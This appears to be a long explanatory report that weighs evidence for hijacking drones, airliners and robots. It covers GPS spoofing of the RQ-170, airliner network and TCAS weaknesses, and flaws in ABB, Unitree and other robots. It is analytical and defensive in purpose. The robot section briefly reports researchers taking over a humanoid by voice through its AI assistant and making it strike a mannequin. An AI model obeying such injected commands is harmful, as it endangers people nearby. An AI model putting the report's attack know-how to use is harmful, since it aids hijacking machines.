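Steering takes separate effort for each vehicle, even if its receiver is undefended. One transmitter gives every receiver in range roughly the same false position. If two drones are hovering 100 metres apart, one east of the other, and false signals place both at the midpoint, the eastern drone corrects for an apparent drift west by flying further east, while the western one flies further west. To steer them both to the same place, the hijacker would have to track each drone and send it its own signals without affecting the other.

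Software could do much of the tracking and calculation, but it would still need sensors that can detect each vehicle and a transmitter within range. An attacker working only over the internet would have to find both near the target. The attacker could also lose control quickly, because the false signals no longer steer the vehicle once a pilot takes over by sight or its software stops using GPS.

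## Iran's capture of an American RQ-170 drone

In December 2011, six months before the Texas team's helicopter test, Iran showed an almost undamaged American stealth drone on television. An Iranian engineer then said his country had hijacked it by using false satellite signals to make it land where Iran wanted. American officials said it had malfunctioned. Neither government has published evidence showing which account is true.

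### What both sides accept

The RQ-170 Sentinel is a jet-powered flying wing that the US Air Force operates for the CIA. On 4 December 2011 Iran claimed to have shot one down. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan responded the same day in ISAF Joint Command's *ISAF releases statement on missing Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (2011), saying that Iran might be referring to an American reconnaissance drone whose operators had "lost control of the aircraft" over western Afghanistan late the previous week.

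Iran soon changed its account. State television now said that Iran had managed to "take over controls" of the drone and bring it down, according to The World. On 8 December, state television broadcast pictures of the aircraft with a dent in the left wing and banners hiding the underside. AIN (2011) notes that Iran had claimed more than a dozen American drones in the preceding years and had never produced one. Unnamed US officials said that the drone had broken into three pieces and Iran had put it back together for display. But President Obama confirmed on 12 December that the United States had asked for it back, AP reported.

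The drone came down near the city of Kashmar, about 140 miles inside Iran. Its location does not by itself show that it was hijacked, because its operators may well have sent it across the border themselves. *U.S. Drone on CIA Mission Before Crashing Into Iran* (Martinez, 2011) reports that, according to US officials, the drone had been on a CIA mission. The defence secretary, Leon Panetta, said that month that the drone campaign over Iran would continue.

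### The engineer's account

The Christian Science Monitor published the fullest version of Iran's claim in *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. The unnamed engineer said that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's command link, which forced it onto autopilot. He said they then sent it false positions, so it landed in Iran as if it had reached its home base in Afghanistan. This method did not require breaking into the command link. The engineer belonged to one of the teams studying the drone after its capture, so he may have been repeating what others had told him.

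Jamming the link is the most believable step, since noise can block even an encrypted signal. Iran had reportedly bought a Russian system called Avtobaza, which the aviation analyst Stephen Trimble told Fox News was "the perfect tool" for targeting a drone's link (*Iran Hijacked Spy Drone With GPS Hack?*). But the drone probably received its commands from a satellite, and an antenna that points at the sky is hard to jam from the ground.

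It is less clear that the autopilot would have landed the drone. David Cenciotti, in The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011), wrote that an RQ-170 that loses its link is supposed to circle until the link returns or the fuel runs out. If he is right, false GPS positions placing the drone at its home base would not have made it land. He also doubted that false positions alone could bring it down safely, since a landing requires the right runway direction and a clear approach. The drone's actual instructions are secret.

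Feeding the drone false positions is the hardest step to accept, because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. John Pike, a satellite expert, said that people who could break such encryption would be robbing banks instead. Richard Langley, a GPS specialist at the University of New Brunswick, suggested that if Iran had jammed the military signals, the receiver might have fallen back on the unencrypted civilian ones, which are much easier to fake. This would work only if the drone's designers had allowed that fallback, and nobody has shown that they did. Both men were speaking to *Wired*, whose article is reprinted in UAS Vision's *Experts Sceptical About Iran's GPS Hack Claim on RQ-170*.

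The drone's motion sensors would also have made GPS spoofing harder. American aeronautical engineers have said that the RQ-170 navigates mainly by these sensors, not by GPS. If its home base was Kandahar, from which it is known to have flown, its computed position would have had to be wrong by almost 800 kilometres when it landed. Good motion sensors drift by only a kilometre or two an hour, so comparing their position estimate with the GPS position would have exposed the error. The drone's software may not have made that comparison, or may have given the GPS position too much weight, as some civilian software does.

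Iran would also have had to know where the drone was. Researchers at ETH Zurich and the University of California, Irvine, had found that an attacker must know the distance to a receiver to within 22.5 metres to take it over without breaking its lock on the signals. UAS Vision's *Experts Rubbish Iran's RQ-170 GPS Hi-jacking Claim* uses this result against Iran's story. The Monitor seems to cite the same paper in support of the story, because the paper also describes how a takeover could succeed. The exact figure matters less in Langley's scenario, in which jamming has already broken the lock. But Iran would still have had to track the drone closely to guide it to a landing, and its designers had built it to be hard to see on radar.

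The engineer also said that the drone's underside was damaged in a rough landing caused by an error of a few metres in altitude, although the landing site and the home base were at almost the same height. Todd Humphreys, who later led the Texas test, told *Wired* that this was "nonsense", because anyone who could falsify the drone's position so precisely could also have controlled its height.

His objection may be too strong. The Texas helicopter measured its height with an altimeter. If the RQ-170 did the same, hijackers would have needed a landing site at the right altitude, as the engineer said. Kandahar's airfield and Kashmar both lie roughly 1,000 metres above sea level. This makes the engineer's account more coherent, although anyone with a map could have found the match afterwards.

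### Explanations without deception

American officials blamed a malfunction but did not describe one. Trimble thought the drone might have run out of fuel and malfunctioned without Iranian interference.

The main problem with this explanation is that a fall from high altitude would normally destroy an aircraft. Dan Goure, an analyst at the Lexington Institute, an American think tank, argued that the intact airframe ruled out an engine or navigation failure, leaving an electronic attack or a fault in the command system. Others thought the drone could have survived an uncontrolled descent. US officials told ABC News, in *U.S. Continues Radio Silence on Drone Held by Iran* (2011), that it might be largely intact depending on how it had glided down. The sceptics' article in UAS Vision suggests that it could have gone into a flat spin and hit the desert belly first, which would also explain the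 damaged underside without any error in altitude.

Iran may instead have jammed the drone without deceiving it. The same article suggests that Iran might have increased jamming around its nuclear sites to keep drones away. A drone that lost its link there, and whose safety procedures then failed, could have flown on until it ran out of fuel. Iran would then have caused the loss without hijacking the drone, because the drone would not have acted on false information. This explanation would also broadly fit both governments' accounts, since Iran credited its electronic warfare unit and the Americans blamed a malfunction.

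A lost link followed by a lucky descent, with or without jamming, seems more likely than a guided landing. It requires one failure and some luck, whereas the engineer's version requires Iran to have found a stealth aircraft, got around its encrypted navigation and landed it on unfamiliar ground. The governments' statements are weak evidence because Iran had good reason to claim a triumph and the United States was unlikely to admit that its best-known spy drone could be stolen in flight.

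Iran benefited from the drone however it came down. AFP's *We will reverse-engineer US drone* (2011) quotes Parviz Sorouri, a member of parliament, saying that Iran would copy it. The Aviationist (2026) describes the resulting aircraft, including a full-size copy unveiled in 2014 and a smaller armed version in 2016. American forces apparently destroyed one of the copies in an air strike in April 2026. The benefit lasted, as it did with the stolen F-35 data. But even if the engineer's version is true, Iran steered one aircraft once and did not use it for a mission.

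### A possible method and a proven use

Humphreys doubted Iran's account before his own test and still doubted it afterwards. In December 2011 he said that military drones had defences against false signals, including aerials on top of the aircraft, some of which could cancel out hostile signals. He thought the engineer either did not understand equipment that Iran had obtained from abroad or was making the story up. WIRED's *Iran's Alleged Drone Hack* (2011) judged that the claim "isn't implausible", but that such a hack would be much harder than Iran's boast suggested.

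In June 2012 Humphreys's team took over its own drone in New Mexico. Some readers saw this as evidence for Iran's account. Terwilliger (2012), a blogger on unmanned aircraft, wrote that the theory of an Iranian GPS attack had "just received some additional support" (his spelling corrected). Humphreys did not draw that conclusion. In July he was asked whether the CIA's drone could have relied on civilian GPS. He answered, "I can't say for sure", but thought its makers would not have been so unwise (Dye, 2012, *Drone Aircraft Hijacked by Students in Test; Could Iran Do It?*). His team had never tried to hijack a military drone, and he doubted that it could. In their account of the test, Shepard and colleagues called the Iranian claims "highly questionable".

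The test showed that false signals can steer a drone, which should have made Iran's story a little more credible to anyone who had thought this impossible. The team also estimated that more than 100 university researchers could build such a transmitter from scratch within a year, so Iran could probably have obtained one. According to the engineer, Iran had been studying American drones since 2007.

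But the test involved a small, hovering drone that used civilian signals, and the team could see where it was. It did not address the main doubts about hijacking the RQ-170, which concern its encrypted signals, its motion sensors and the difficulty of locating it. Showing that a method can work removes one reason to doubt that it was used. Showing that it was used requires evidence that a hijacking would be expected to leave and a malfunction probably would not. The intact airframe is only weak evidence, because a lucky descent after a malfunction could also explain it.

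American drones could be vulnerable to hacking even if Iran did not hijack this one. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former Justice Department official, doubted the hijacking story but argued in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?* (2011) that it exposed a real weakness. He argued that American drones had been so successful partly because they had rarely faced an enemy skilled in hacking.

### Iran's later claims

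In February 2019 a Revolutionary Guards commander, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said that Iran had taken control of "seven to eight" American drones over Syria and Iraq. An Iranian news agency published video that seemed to come from the drones' own cameras. *Has Iran Been Hacking U.S. Drones?*, by Bellingcat, a group that investigates public images, matched buildings in the video to satellite pictures of the area around Haditha, Iraq. The video showed a drone, probably a US Army Gray Eagle, making a forced landing on rough ground. Another aircraft then destroyed it. Satellite pictures of the crater date the strike to July 2016.

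Bellingcat concluded that the footage was probably genuine but did not support Iran's claim that it had controlled the drone. If Iran had been flying the drone, it could have crashed it much harder or tried to bring it to Iranian territory. Watching a drone's video is also a much smaller achievement than flying it, and militants in Iraq had intercepted unencrypted American video in the 2000s with cheap software. Bellingcat could not establish how Iran had obtained the footage, and thought it might have come from one of America's allies.

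During the war of 2026 Iran made many more claims, and American officials confirmed some of the losses. In September they told CBS News that Iranian forces had brought down at least two MQ-1 drones, which is not the same as taking them over (*Iran downed at least 2 unmanned American aircraft in recent days*).

The loss most like the RQ-170's came on 9 April. Autonomy Global's *U.S. Navy Investigates Loss of $220M MQ-4C Triton Drone Over Persian Gulf* reports that a Triton surveillance drone suddenly turned towards Iran while signalling that it had lost communications, then descended from about 50,000 feet. Israeli sources suspected electronic attack. The turn would fit deception, but damage or navigation errors might also have caused it.

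Iran has since claimed to have captured several drones intact near the Strait of Hormuz. Bahtic (2026), in *Iran claims capture of US MQM-170 drone near Strait of Hormuz*, reports a 16 November statement by the Revolutionary Guards' navy that it had disrupted a drone's controls, taken over its guidance and landed it near Qeshm Island. It was supposedly the eighth drone captured intact in the area, and the fourth MQM-170. Iran's state broadcaster, PressTV, put the count at ten by 6 December in *Iran captures 10th US drone in Strait of Hormuz using electronic warfare* (2026).

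Repeated captures would be harder to explain as malfunctions than the single one in 2011. However, the MQM-170 is a cheap target drone, normally used for shooting practice. Trevithick (2026), in *Let's Talk About The U.S. Target Drone Iran Claims To Have Recovered*, suggests that American forces could be using it to provoke Iran's air defences into revealing themselves. If so, they would expect to lose some. Users often recover and reuse target drones, so one may survive an uncontrolled landing. Even a proven takeover of such a drone would reveal little about whether Iran could have hijacked a stealth aircraft with military navigation.

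### Evidence that could settle the case

In March 2026 the London defence institute IISS still described the circumstances of the RQ-170's crash as "not fully explained" (IISS, 2026). Iran could probably explain them, since in 2013 it released video from the drone's camera and Hajizadeh said Iran had decoded all the data on board. But the video came from earlier flights out of Kandahar.

A navigation record from the last flight would be far more useful, if the drone kept one and it survived. It could show the positions calculated from the satellite receiver and from the motion sensors. A gap between them that grew to hundreds of kilometres would be strong evidence of deception, provided outsiders could check that Iran had not altered the record. If the two agreed until the end, the engineer's story would be false. Photographs of the underside would help too, because a drone whose navigation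 system placed it at its home base should have lowered its wheels to land.

The United States could publish what it had programmed the drone to do after losing its link, and whether the receiver could fall back on civilian signals. Both facts were valuable secrets in 2011 but may matter less now. Civilian signals strong enough to mislead a drone at high altitude could also have reached nearby airliners. Any reports from airline crews of false positions around Kashmar in the first days of December 2011 would support Iran's account without depending on either government.

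## Claims of hacking airliners in flight

Several security researchers have claimed that a hacker could take control of an airliner, and one reportedly told the FBI that he had briefly done so as a passenger. As with the RQ-170, the public evidence is much weaker than the claims. Nobody has published proof of using a hack to move an airliner's flight controls or change its engine power, in the air or on the ground.

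### How airliners separate their networks

*Aviation Cybersecurity* (2020), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes three groups of computers on a modern airliner. The most heavily protected group flies the aircraft and includes flight controls, navigation and equipment for communicating with air traffic control. A second group serves the airline, for example by recording faults for mechanics and supplying charts to the pilots. The third provides passengers with films and internet access.

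The map on a seatback screen needs the aircraft's position and speed, which travel from the cockpit to the cabin over a one-way link. The flight controls need no data from the cabin, so designers can leave out a path in the other direction.

The Boeing 737 and Airbus A320 use wiring based on a 1977 standard, in which each line carries data one way. An attacker would need to control the computer at the sending end of the right line, which isn't necessary on a car's CAN bus. Pen Test Partners, a security firm that tests aircraft systems, adds that these models have no network that would let someone upload software from a laptop.

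Newer airliners, such as the Boeing 787 and Airbus A350, send more of their data over two-way networks, so the separation between cabin and flight systems depends more on software. Four cybersecurity experts warned in GAO's 2015 report *Air Traffic Control* that firewalls, which filter traffic between networks, are software and can be hacked like any other. A passenger who hacked a firewall might be able to reach the flight systems if the cabin and cockpit shared wiring or a router. The FAA had set extra security requirements for both models because of their increased connectivity.

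### Links that cross the boundaries

Even a well-separated aircraft needs software updates. Mechanics install them with special loading devices, and some older 737s still use floppy disks. A switch in the wheels prevents anyone from changing the flight software unless the aircraft is on the ground. This stops a hacker from changing it in flight, but doesn't help if someone has already tampered with the software or the mechanic's equipment. GAO also warns that airlines could unknowingly install counterfeit parts containing malicious code.

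Attackers might also get in through pilots' tablets. These used to have no connection to the flight systems during flight, but by 2020 companies were developing tablets that could send instructions directly to the flight management system, the computer that stores the route and guides the autopilot along it. Airliners also exchange data with airport networks at the gate.

Airliners in flight send and receive short text messages, including weather reports and flight plans, over radio or satellite through a system called ACARS. ACARS does not check who sent a message, so someone could forge a flight plan. Pilots normally review a new route before activating it, so they could spot a forgery. Satellite links also bring the internet into the cabin, and the experts in the 2015 report thought airlines should treat this as a direct connection between the aircraft and the outside world.

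### Teso's simulator and Roberts's engine

In April 2013 Hugo Teso, a security consultant and trained pilot, told a conference in Amsterdam that he could control an aircraft remotely by using an Android app he had written to send forged messages to its flight management system. He had tested the method only on a simulator built partly from training software. Schneier (2013), in *Remotely Hijacking an Aircraft*, was sceptical and could not tell how much of the result depended on the simulator.

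The FAA replied that the technique did not work on certified flight equipment and could not prevent a pilot from overriding the autopilot. Training software can share code with the real system, so Teso may have found real flaws, but he did not show that they exist in the software used in flight or that the crew would be unable to respond.

According to a 2015 FBI affidavit, Chris Roberts, an American security researcher, said he had broken into entertainment systems on Boeing and Airbus aircraft 15 to 20 times between 2011 and 2014 by connecting a laptop to boxes under the seats. He reportedly said that on one flight he had altered the code of a computer that manages thrust, making one engine increase power and the aircraft move sideways.

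Phil Polstra, a professor of digital forensics and commercial pilot, explained why such an attack would be difficult in The Register's *Airplane HACK PANIC! Hold on, it's surely a STORM in a TEACUP* (2015). The system that shows engine readings to the crew sends position and speed to the entertainment system over a one-way link. Roberts would have had to send data backwards over that link, take over the display system, and make the engine's computer accept commands from it. He would also have had to stop the thrust levers from immediately sending the correct command. Even then, a pilot could have cancelled the change by moving a lever.

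Boeing said that its entertainment systems were isolated from flight and navigation systems. A senior law enforcement official, quoted by Good Morning America, said there was "no credible information" that anyone could reach the flight controls through the entertainment systems. AirlineRatings' *Electronic claims debunked* adds that no pilots had reported a change in thrust or course.

There is better evidence that Roberts tampered with the entertainment equipment, since the FBI reported damage to a box near his seat after a flight in April 2015. That damage does not support his claim to have controlled an engine. Roberts said that the FBI had taken his remarks out of context, and he had previously described making an aircraft climb only in a simulation. According to Fox News, he did not say when he had taken control of the engine. Airliners record their engine settings, so a date and flight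 number might have allowed investigators to check his claim.

### The parked Boeing 757

On 19 September 2016, the US Department of Homeland Security obtained a Boeing 757 for testing. Two days later, a team led by Robert Hickey broke into its systems by radio while it was parked at the airport in Atlantic City. Schneier's *Remote Hack of a Boeing 757* quotes Hickey calling this a "remote, non-cooperative, penetration". The team didn't touch the aircraft or have an insider's help, and its equipment could have passed through airport security.

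This is the strongest of the claims, because the target was a real airliner and a government official described the result. But Hickey said only that his team had "establish[ed] a presence" on the aircraft's systems, and the details are classified. The team could have reached a maintenance computer, the entertainment system or something more important. Boeing observed the test and said the test revealed no vulnerabilities in the 757 or any other Boeing aircraft. That is hard to reconcile with Hickey's account unless he and Boeing meant different things by a vulnerability.

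A parked aircraft may also be easier to attack than a flying one, because some of its systems allow certain changes only on the ground. Boeing designed the 757 in the late 1970s, before airliners had internet connections, so the team may well have entered through equipment added later. Owners are still adding such equipment. Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026) describes new FAA requirements for 757s that Honeywell is modifying, because the changes may make the aircraft easier to reach from outside networks.

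### Santamarta's satellite links and the 787

In 2018 Ruben Santamarta, of the security firm IOActive, reported that from the ground he could reach satellite communications equipment on hundreds of airliners in flight. An aviation industry group answered that its members had studied the problem years before and put safeguards in place. But at least one equipment supplier issued a patch, according to Smithsonian Magazine, which suggests he had found a real flaw. Santamarta said the flaws did not threaten the safety of the aircraft. They could have let an attacker interfere with the cabin's internet connection or attack passengers' devices, but not control how the aircraft flew.

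Santamarta's claim about the Boeing 787 the following year was more serious. He had found some of the aircraft's software on a Boeing server open to the internet, and in its code he identified flaws in a system that provides information to the crew and maintenance staff. The system is in the airline's group of computers, between the cabin and the flight controls. Santamarta argued that an attacker might use it to reach more critical systems, but he had no 787 to test this on.

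Boeing said that it had tested his scenarios in a laboratory and on a real 787, and that other protections stopped the attacks from reaching any critical system. It also complained that he had examined only one part of the network. Boeing was in a much better position to know, but it did not publish its tests, so outsiders had only incomplete research and the manufacturer's assurance to judge by. The FAA said it was satisfied with Boeing's assessment. GAO reports that Boeing later responded to a researcher's 2019 claims by setting up a formal way for researchers to report flaws.

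### False collision warnings

An attacker may not need to enter an aircraft's computers. Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS II, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft. If it calculates that another aircraft is dangerously close, it orders the pilots to climb or descend. Pilots train to obey immediately, even if a controller tells them otherwise. In 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend while their TCAS was ordering a climb.

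Researchers from Italy and Switzerland showed in a laboratory that false radio signals could deceive certified TCAS collision-avoidance equipment. In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) issued an advisory about the two flaws involved. The first lets an attacker put fake aircraft on the pilots' display and possibly trigger an order to climb or descend, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-9310* (2025), an entry in a public database of security flaws. The second affects aircraft with older transponders, the radios that answer other aircraft and ground stations. An attacker who imitates a ground station can turn off the orders to climb or descend, so pilots would not receive them before a real collision.

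CISA knew of no malicious use of either flaw and thought exploitation unlikely outside a laboratory. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-11166* (2025) describes the flaws as complex to exploit and not exploitable remotely, presumably because an attacker needs a radio within range, not just an internet connection. Newer equipment fixes the second flaw, but CISA offered no fix for the first.

Pilots have already received false orders of this kind by accident. On 1 March 2025 several crews approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport got warnings about aircraft that did not exist, and some broke off their landings. Senator Ted Cruz later said that the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the warnings by testing counter-drone equipment nearby. TCAS is effective because pilots obey it, so a false signal can move a real airliner. But an order to climb or descend usually changes the plane's altitude by only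 a few hundred feet, and the pilots then return to their route, so an attacker could disturb a flight but not choose its destination.

GAO describes similar weaknesses in other radio systems. Aircraft broadcast their positions without encryption or proof of identity, so an attacker could make nonexistent aircraft appear nearby, although a controller might help the pilots sort out the confusion. False landing-guidance signals would be more dangerous in fog, when the crew cannot see where the runway really is. Unlike these demonstrated or theoretical attacks, false satellite navigation signals already affect airliners in flight.

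### What regulators check

In 2020 GAO found no known cyberattack on an airliner in service, but it criticised how the FAA checked airliners' cybersecurity. FAA engineers relied on manufacturers to identify problems, explain the solutions and propose the tests, and did not search system designs for weaknesses themselves. Most of the manufacturers GAO interviewed did not routinely use independent testers, and the FAA did not require them to tell airlines what testing they had done. The FAA also had no staff dedicated to overseeing cybersecurity on airliners.

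GAO has since closed all six of its recommendations as implemented, and the FAA now trains staff in the subject. But the FAA rejected independent testing of aircraft in service, arguing that it might corrupt their systems and put safety at risk. That worry is reasonable for aircraft that will soon carry passengers again, but without such tests outsiders have few chances to find out how well the separation holds after years of repairs and modifications.

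As of July 2026, GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) still found no reports of a successful cyberattack on avionics, the electronics that fly and navigate an aircraft. The lack of reports is good evidence that nobody has openly taken over an airliner, since pilots and flight recorders would probably reveal it. It is weaker evidence against an unnoticed intrusion that did not affect the flight.

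The United States has no general security rule for the design of airliners, so the FAA sets special conditions for individual designs, as it did for the 787 and A350. If these conditions require an airline to take precautions, the airline must also run a security programme for the aircraft's network. In August 2024, the FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* proposed to turn the usual conditions into a standard rule and bring it closer to other countries' rules. The FAA had still not finalised the proposal in July 2026. The rule would make certification faster and more consistent, but the FAA intends to keep the substance of its current requirements.

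Europe has gone further. Since 2021, its aviation safety agency's general design standards for large aircraft have included network security. Separate rules requiring aviation organisations to manage their own information security risks took effect for aircraft designers and manufacturers in October 2025, and for airlines, maintenance companies and air traffic control in February 2026. Covering maintenance companies matters because their laptops and loading devices can bypass the barriers between the cabin and the cockpit.

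National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026) reports that an American order from February 2026 requires owners of certain Bombardier aircraft to fit locks to network connections to keep unauthorised people out.

### What the crew can overrule

No public demonstration on an airliner has achieved even the lowest degree of control over its flight. The laboratory experiments on TCAS come closest, because pilots who followed a false order would disturb the aircraft's path. The 757 test may have achieved more than Hickey could reveal.

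If an attacker got the autopilot to follow a forged route, either pilot could still disconnect it with a button and fly by hand, so the attacker would keep control only until the crew noticed and reacted. To steer the aircraft to a chosen place, the attacker would have to keep the crew from noticing, perhaps by falsifying several instruments at once. That deception would be hard to keep up for long if the pilots could see the ground clearly and a controller was watching on radar.

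Pilots are least able to protect an aircraft when the fault lies in automation that they do not understand or cannot fully disconnect. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor caused an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly. Neither aircraft had been hacked. The pilots could stop the system with switches that cut power to the tail's motor. The second crew did this, but could not then move the tail by hand at high speed. When they restored power, the system pushed the nose down again. On aircraft with electronic flight controls, such as the A320 and 787, even the pilots' own commands normally pass through computers.

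Malicious software in one of those computers would therefore be much more dangerous than a hacked entertainment system. An attacker would most plausibly install it before takeoff, through the supplier or the maintenance process. Like a malicious update to a fleet of cars, this could affect many aircraft at once, but the attacker would have to get the altered code past extensive checks. Industry officials told GAO that changing one line of safety-critical flight software can take a year and cost about $1 million, mostly because of testing and review. The same process delays repairs, so a known flaw in flight software may remain in service for a long time.

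## Taking over factory, household and walking robots

Researchers have much better evidence for robot takeovers than for airliner takeovers, because they can buy a robot, attack it at home and film the result. Robots also bear more directly on whether a hijacked machine can do useful work, because some have hands, while a stolen car can do little more than carry things or hit them.

### Factory arms

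In 2017 Davide Quarta and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano, working with Trend Micro, published the best-known attack on an industrial robot, an arm made by ABB. A controller beside the arm turns each instruction in a stored program into motor movements. The team got into the controller over a network and changed the settings it used to correct the arm's motion, so that an arm programmed to draw a straight line drew it slightly wrong. They could also make the operator's handheld panel show that the motors were off when they were on. ABB fixed the flaws. The team also found 28 industrial robots that anyone could contact directly over the internet.

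A small error like this could spoil a batch of parts before anyone noticed, but it only disrupts the arm's normal work. An intruder who replaced the whole program could choose every movement, so giving the arm new tasks seems possible in principle. The arm would still be bolted to the floor and limited to one tool and whatever material the production line brought it.

Later attacks mostly aimed at stopping robots or weakening their protections. The security firm IOActive examined more than a dozen robots in 2017, found nearly 50 flaws and broke into industrial arms designed to work beside people without a cage. In 2018 it infected two SoftBank humanoids, NAO and Pepper, with trial ransomware that disrupted them and blocked a factory reset, according to IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026). *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) lists Akerbeltz, a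 2020 program, as the first documented ransomware for industrial robots.

Wheeled factory robots may be more useful to a hijacker than robot arms. MiR, a Danish company, makes carts that carry loads around a building and find their own way. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10270*, an entry in a public database of security flaws, describes how a stranger could take control of a MiR cart by radio because its wireless connection came with well-known default passwords. The finders confirmed this on two models, and MiR said it might apply to three more. The intruder could then use MiR's own control screens to send the cart somewhere, which would take no robotics skill because the cart would do the navigating. The entry does not record anyone making a cart complete a delivery. A second entry, GCVE's *CVE-2020-10276* (2020), describes how default passwords on a safety controller let an intruder disable safety features.

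### Household robots

In May 2024 strangers hijacked Ecovacs robot vacuums in homes in several American cities, steering them and shouting racist abuse through their speakers. Australia's ABC reported that one vacuum chased its owner's dog. These are among the few malicious takeovers of any machine in which the hijacker chose where it went, although the vacuums moved only within the home.

The discoveries of 2026 involved far more machines, but the largest figures are for robots that a researcher could see on a network. A researcher known as tokay0 found that he could use the digital certificate inside one Shark vacuum to send commands to other Shark vacuums connected to the same regional cloud servers. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that he watched one region for 24 hours and saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers. About 674,000 of those vacuums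 sent a reply associated with the command feature. He took control of one, which he had bought for the purpose. On models with the right hardware, he could also get the live camera feed, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal wanted to drive his new DJI Romo vacuum with a games controller and found that DJI's servers gave him access to about 7,000 Romo vacuums in 24 countries. He told The Verge that he could have driven them and watched through their cameras. He showed a journalist the battery level and floor plan of one vacuum, but there seems to be no report that he drove a stranger's vacuum.

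That autumn Azdoufal got into the servers behind Eiliko, a talking toy robot. According to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), he could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the maker's entire active fleet. He also changed the behaviour of one reporter's toy, with her knowledge. It told her that her parents had died in a car accident, and in a later test it gave sexually explicit orders. Azdoufal said an attacker could make similar changes to every Eiliko at once.

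He may be right, since a server that accepts a false command for one robot will probably accept it for the next. But nobody tested this on thousands of machines, and a company might notice the traffic. DJI and Shark's maker fixed their flaws on their own servers, which protected every vacuum at once, as Subaru's fix had done for its cars.

A robot vacuum gives a hijacker very little physical force. It can trip someone or spy on them, but most models cannot pick anything up, though a few new ones have a small arm.

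### Walking robots

Much of the published work on walking robots concerns one Chinese manufacturer, Unitree. This may be partly because its robots are cheap and easy to buy, the explanation Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the Spanish security firm Alias Robotics, gave IEEE Spectrum. So the long list of Unitree flaws does not show that other makers' robots are safer.

In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in two Unitree robot dogs, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. Someone within Bluetooth range could gain complete control of the robot's computer through the feature that connects it to Wi-Fi, because every robot trusted the same encryption keys. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that their published demonstration only made a robot restart. Makris said an attacker could do much more, such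 as hide software that steals data and blocks updates. Blocking updates would make the takeover harder to end, although the owner could still remove the battery. The researchers had contacted Unitree in May, but it had stopped replying by July. After they published the flaw, the company said it had completed most of the fixes.

*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two more flaws in the Go2, which Laflamme and a colleague found during a week of work on a robot they had bought themselves. Each flaw let them run their own software with full privileges, and they set it to start when someone pressed a button combination on the robot's ordinary controller. In October 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another Go2 flaw, with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 and no known use by attackers.

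Olivier Laflamme's most serious finding, from August 2026, concerned the G1 EDU, a version of Unitree's smaller humanoid. From Bluetooth range, he gained full control of the computer that runs its movement, cameras and speakers. The robot protected part of the Bluetooth connection with a secret key, but Unitree's cloud service would give any customer the key to anyone's robot. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) also describes a separate route he found over the local network.

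A hijacker with full control of a robot's computer may still need more software to make it do a particular task. The G1's own software handles balance and leg movements, so a hijacker can steer it with simple commands. But making it fetch a tool or open a particular door would take additional software, unless the owner had already installed it.

The clearest demonstration of a violent act took place at a hacking event in Shanghai in late 2025. Researchers from the Chinese security group DarkNavy reportedly took over a Unitree humanoid by speaking to it, exploiting a flaw in its AI assistant. On their order, it approached a mannequin and struck it. This shows more control than making a robot wave its arms, because the researchers chose both the action and the target. But the mannequin was standing still on a stage a short distance away, and the researchers could see everything.

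The Vision 60, a robot dog used by soldiers and made by the American company Ghost Robotics, has similar problems. Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, published an advisory on it in late 2026. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop without logging in. Another flaw let a second controller join a session without the operator noticing. A third, recorded in CERT CVE's *CVE-2026-12991*, let an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control. INCIBE knew of no fix for these flaws.

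The third flaw matters most for how long a hijacking might last. In most of the other cases, the owner could try to send a competing command. But a soldier who loses the radio connection to a Vision 60 would have to reach the robot or block the attacker's signal. The attacker also has to stay within reach of the robot's network. The advisory describes what the flaws allow and doesn't report an attack on a robot in military service.

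### Spreading from robot to robot

Makris and Finisterre called the flaw they reported in 2025 "wormable", meaning that malicious software could use it to copy itself between robots without human help. An infected robot would search for other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and infect them, and those robots would do the same.

IEEE Spectrum reports no test of such spread in 2025. Laflamme tested it in 2026 on two G1 robots in one room. The Shanghai team also used its first robot to reach a second one that was not connected to the internet, but there is no sign in reports of the event that the software then kept spreading on its own. The public evidence therefore covers only pairs of robots, and the armies of infected robots that Makris warned about remain a projection.

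A worm keeps growing only if each infected robot infects more than one other robot on average. This might happen in a warehouse or showroom full of the same model. It is much less likely in a city where the nearest other G1 is several streets away, although robots that travel could carry the infection between sites. A worm that spread through the manufacturer's servers would not need the robots to be near each other.

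The G1 attack needed secret keys from those servers. In July 2026, before Laflamme published, Unitree began checking ownership, so an attacker now needs either an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. Unitree reportedly blocked the rest of the attack with an update on 1 September, but Laflamme has not checked the update. Closing the server flaw stops new infections by this route but would presumably not remove software already on a robot.

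### The database of robot flaws

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software they use. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the first analysis of the database, which used data up to 16 November. Attackers could exploit 897 of the 1,134 assessed flaws (79%) over a network or from nearby. Only 8 require touching the hardware, and most of the others presumably require access to software already running on the machine.

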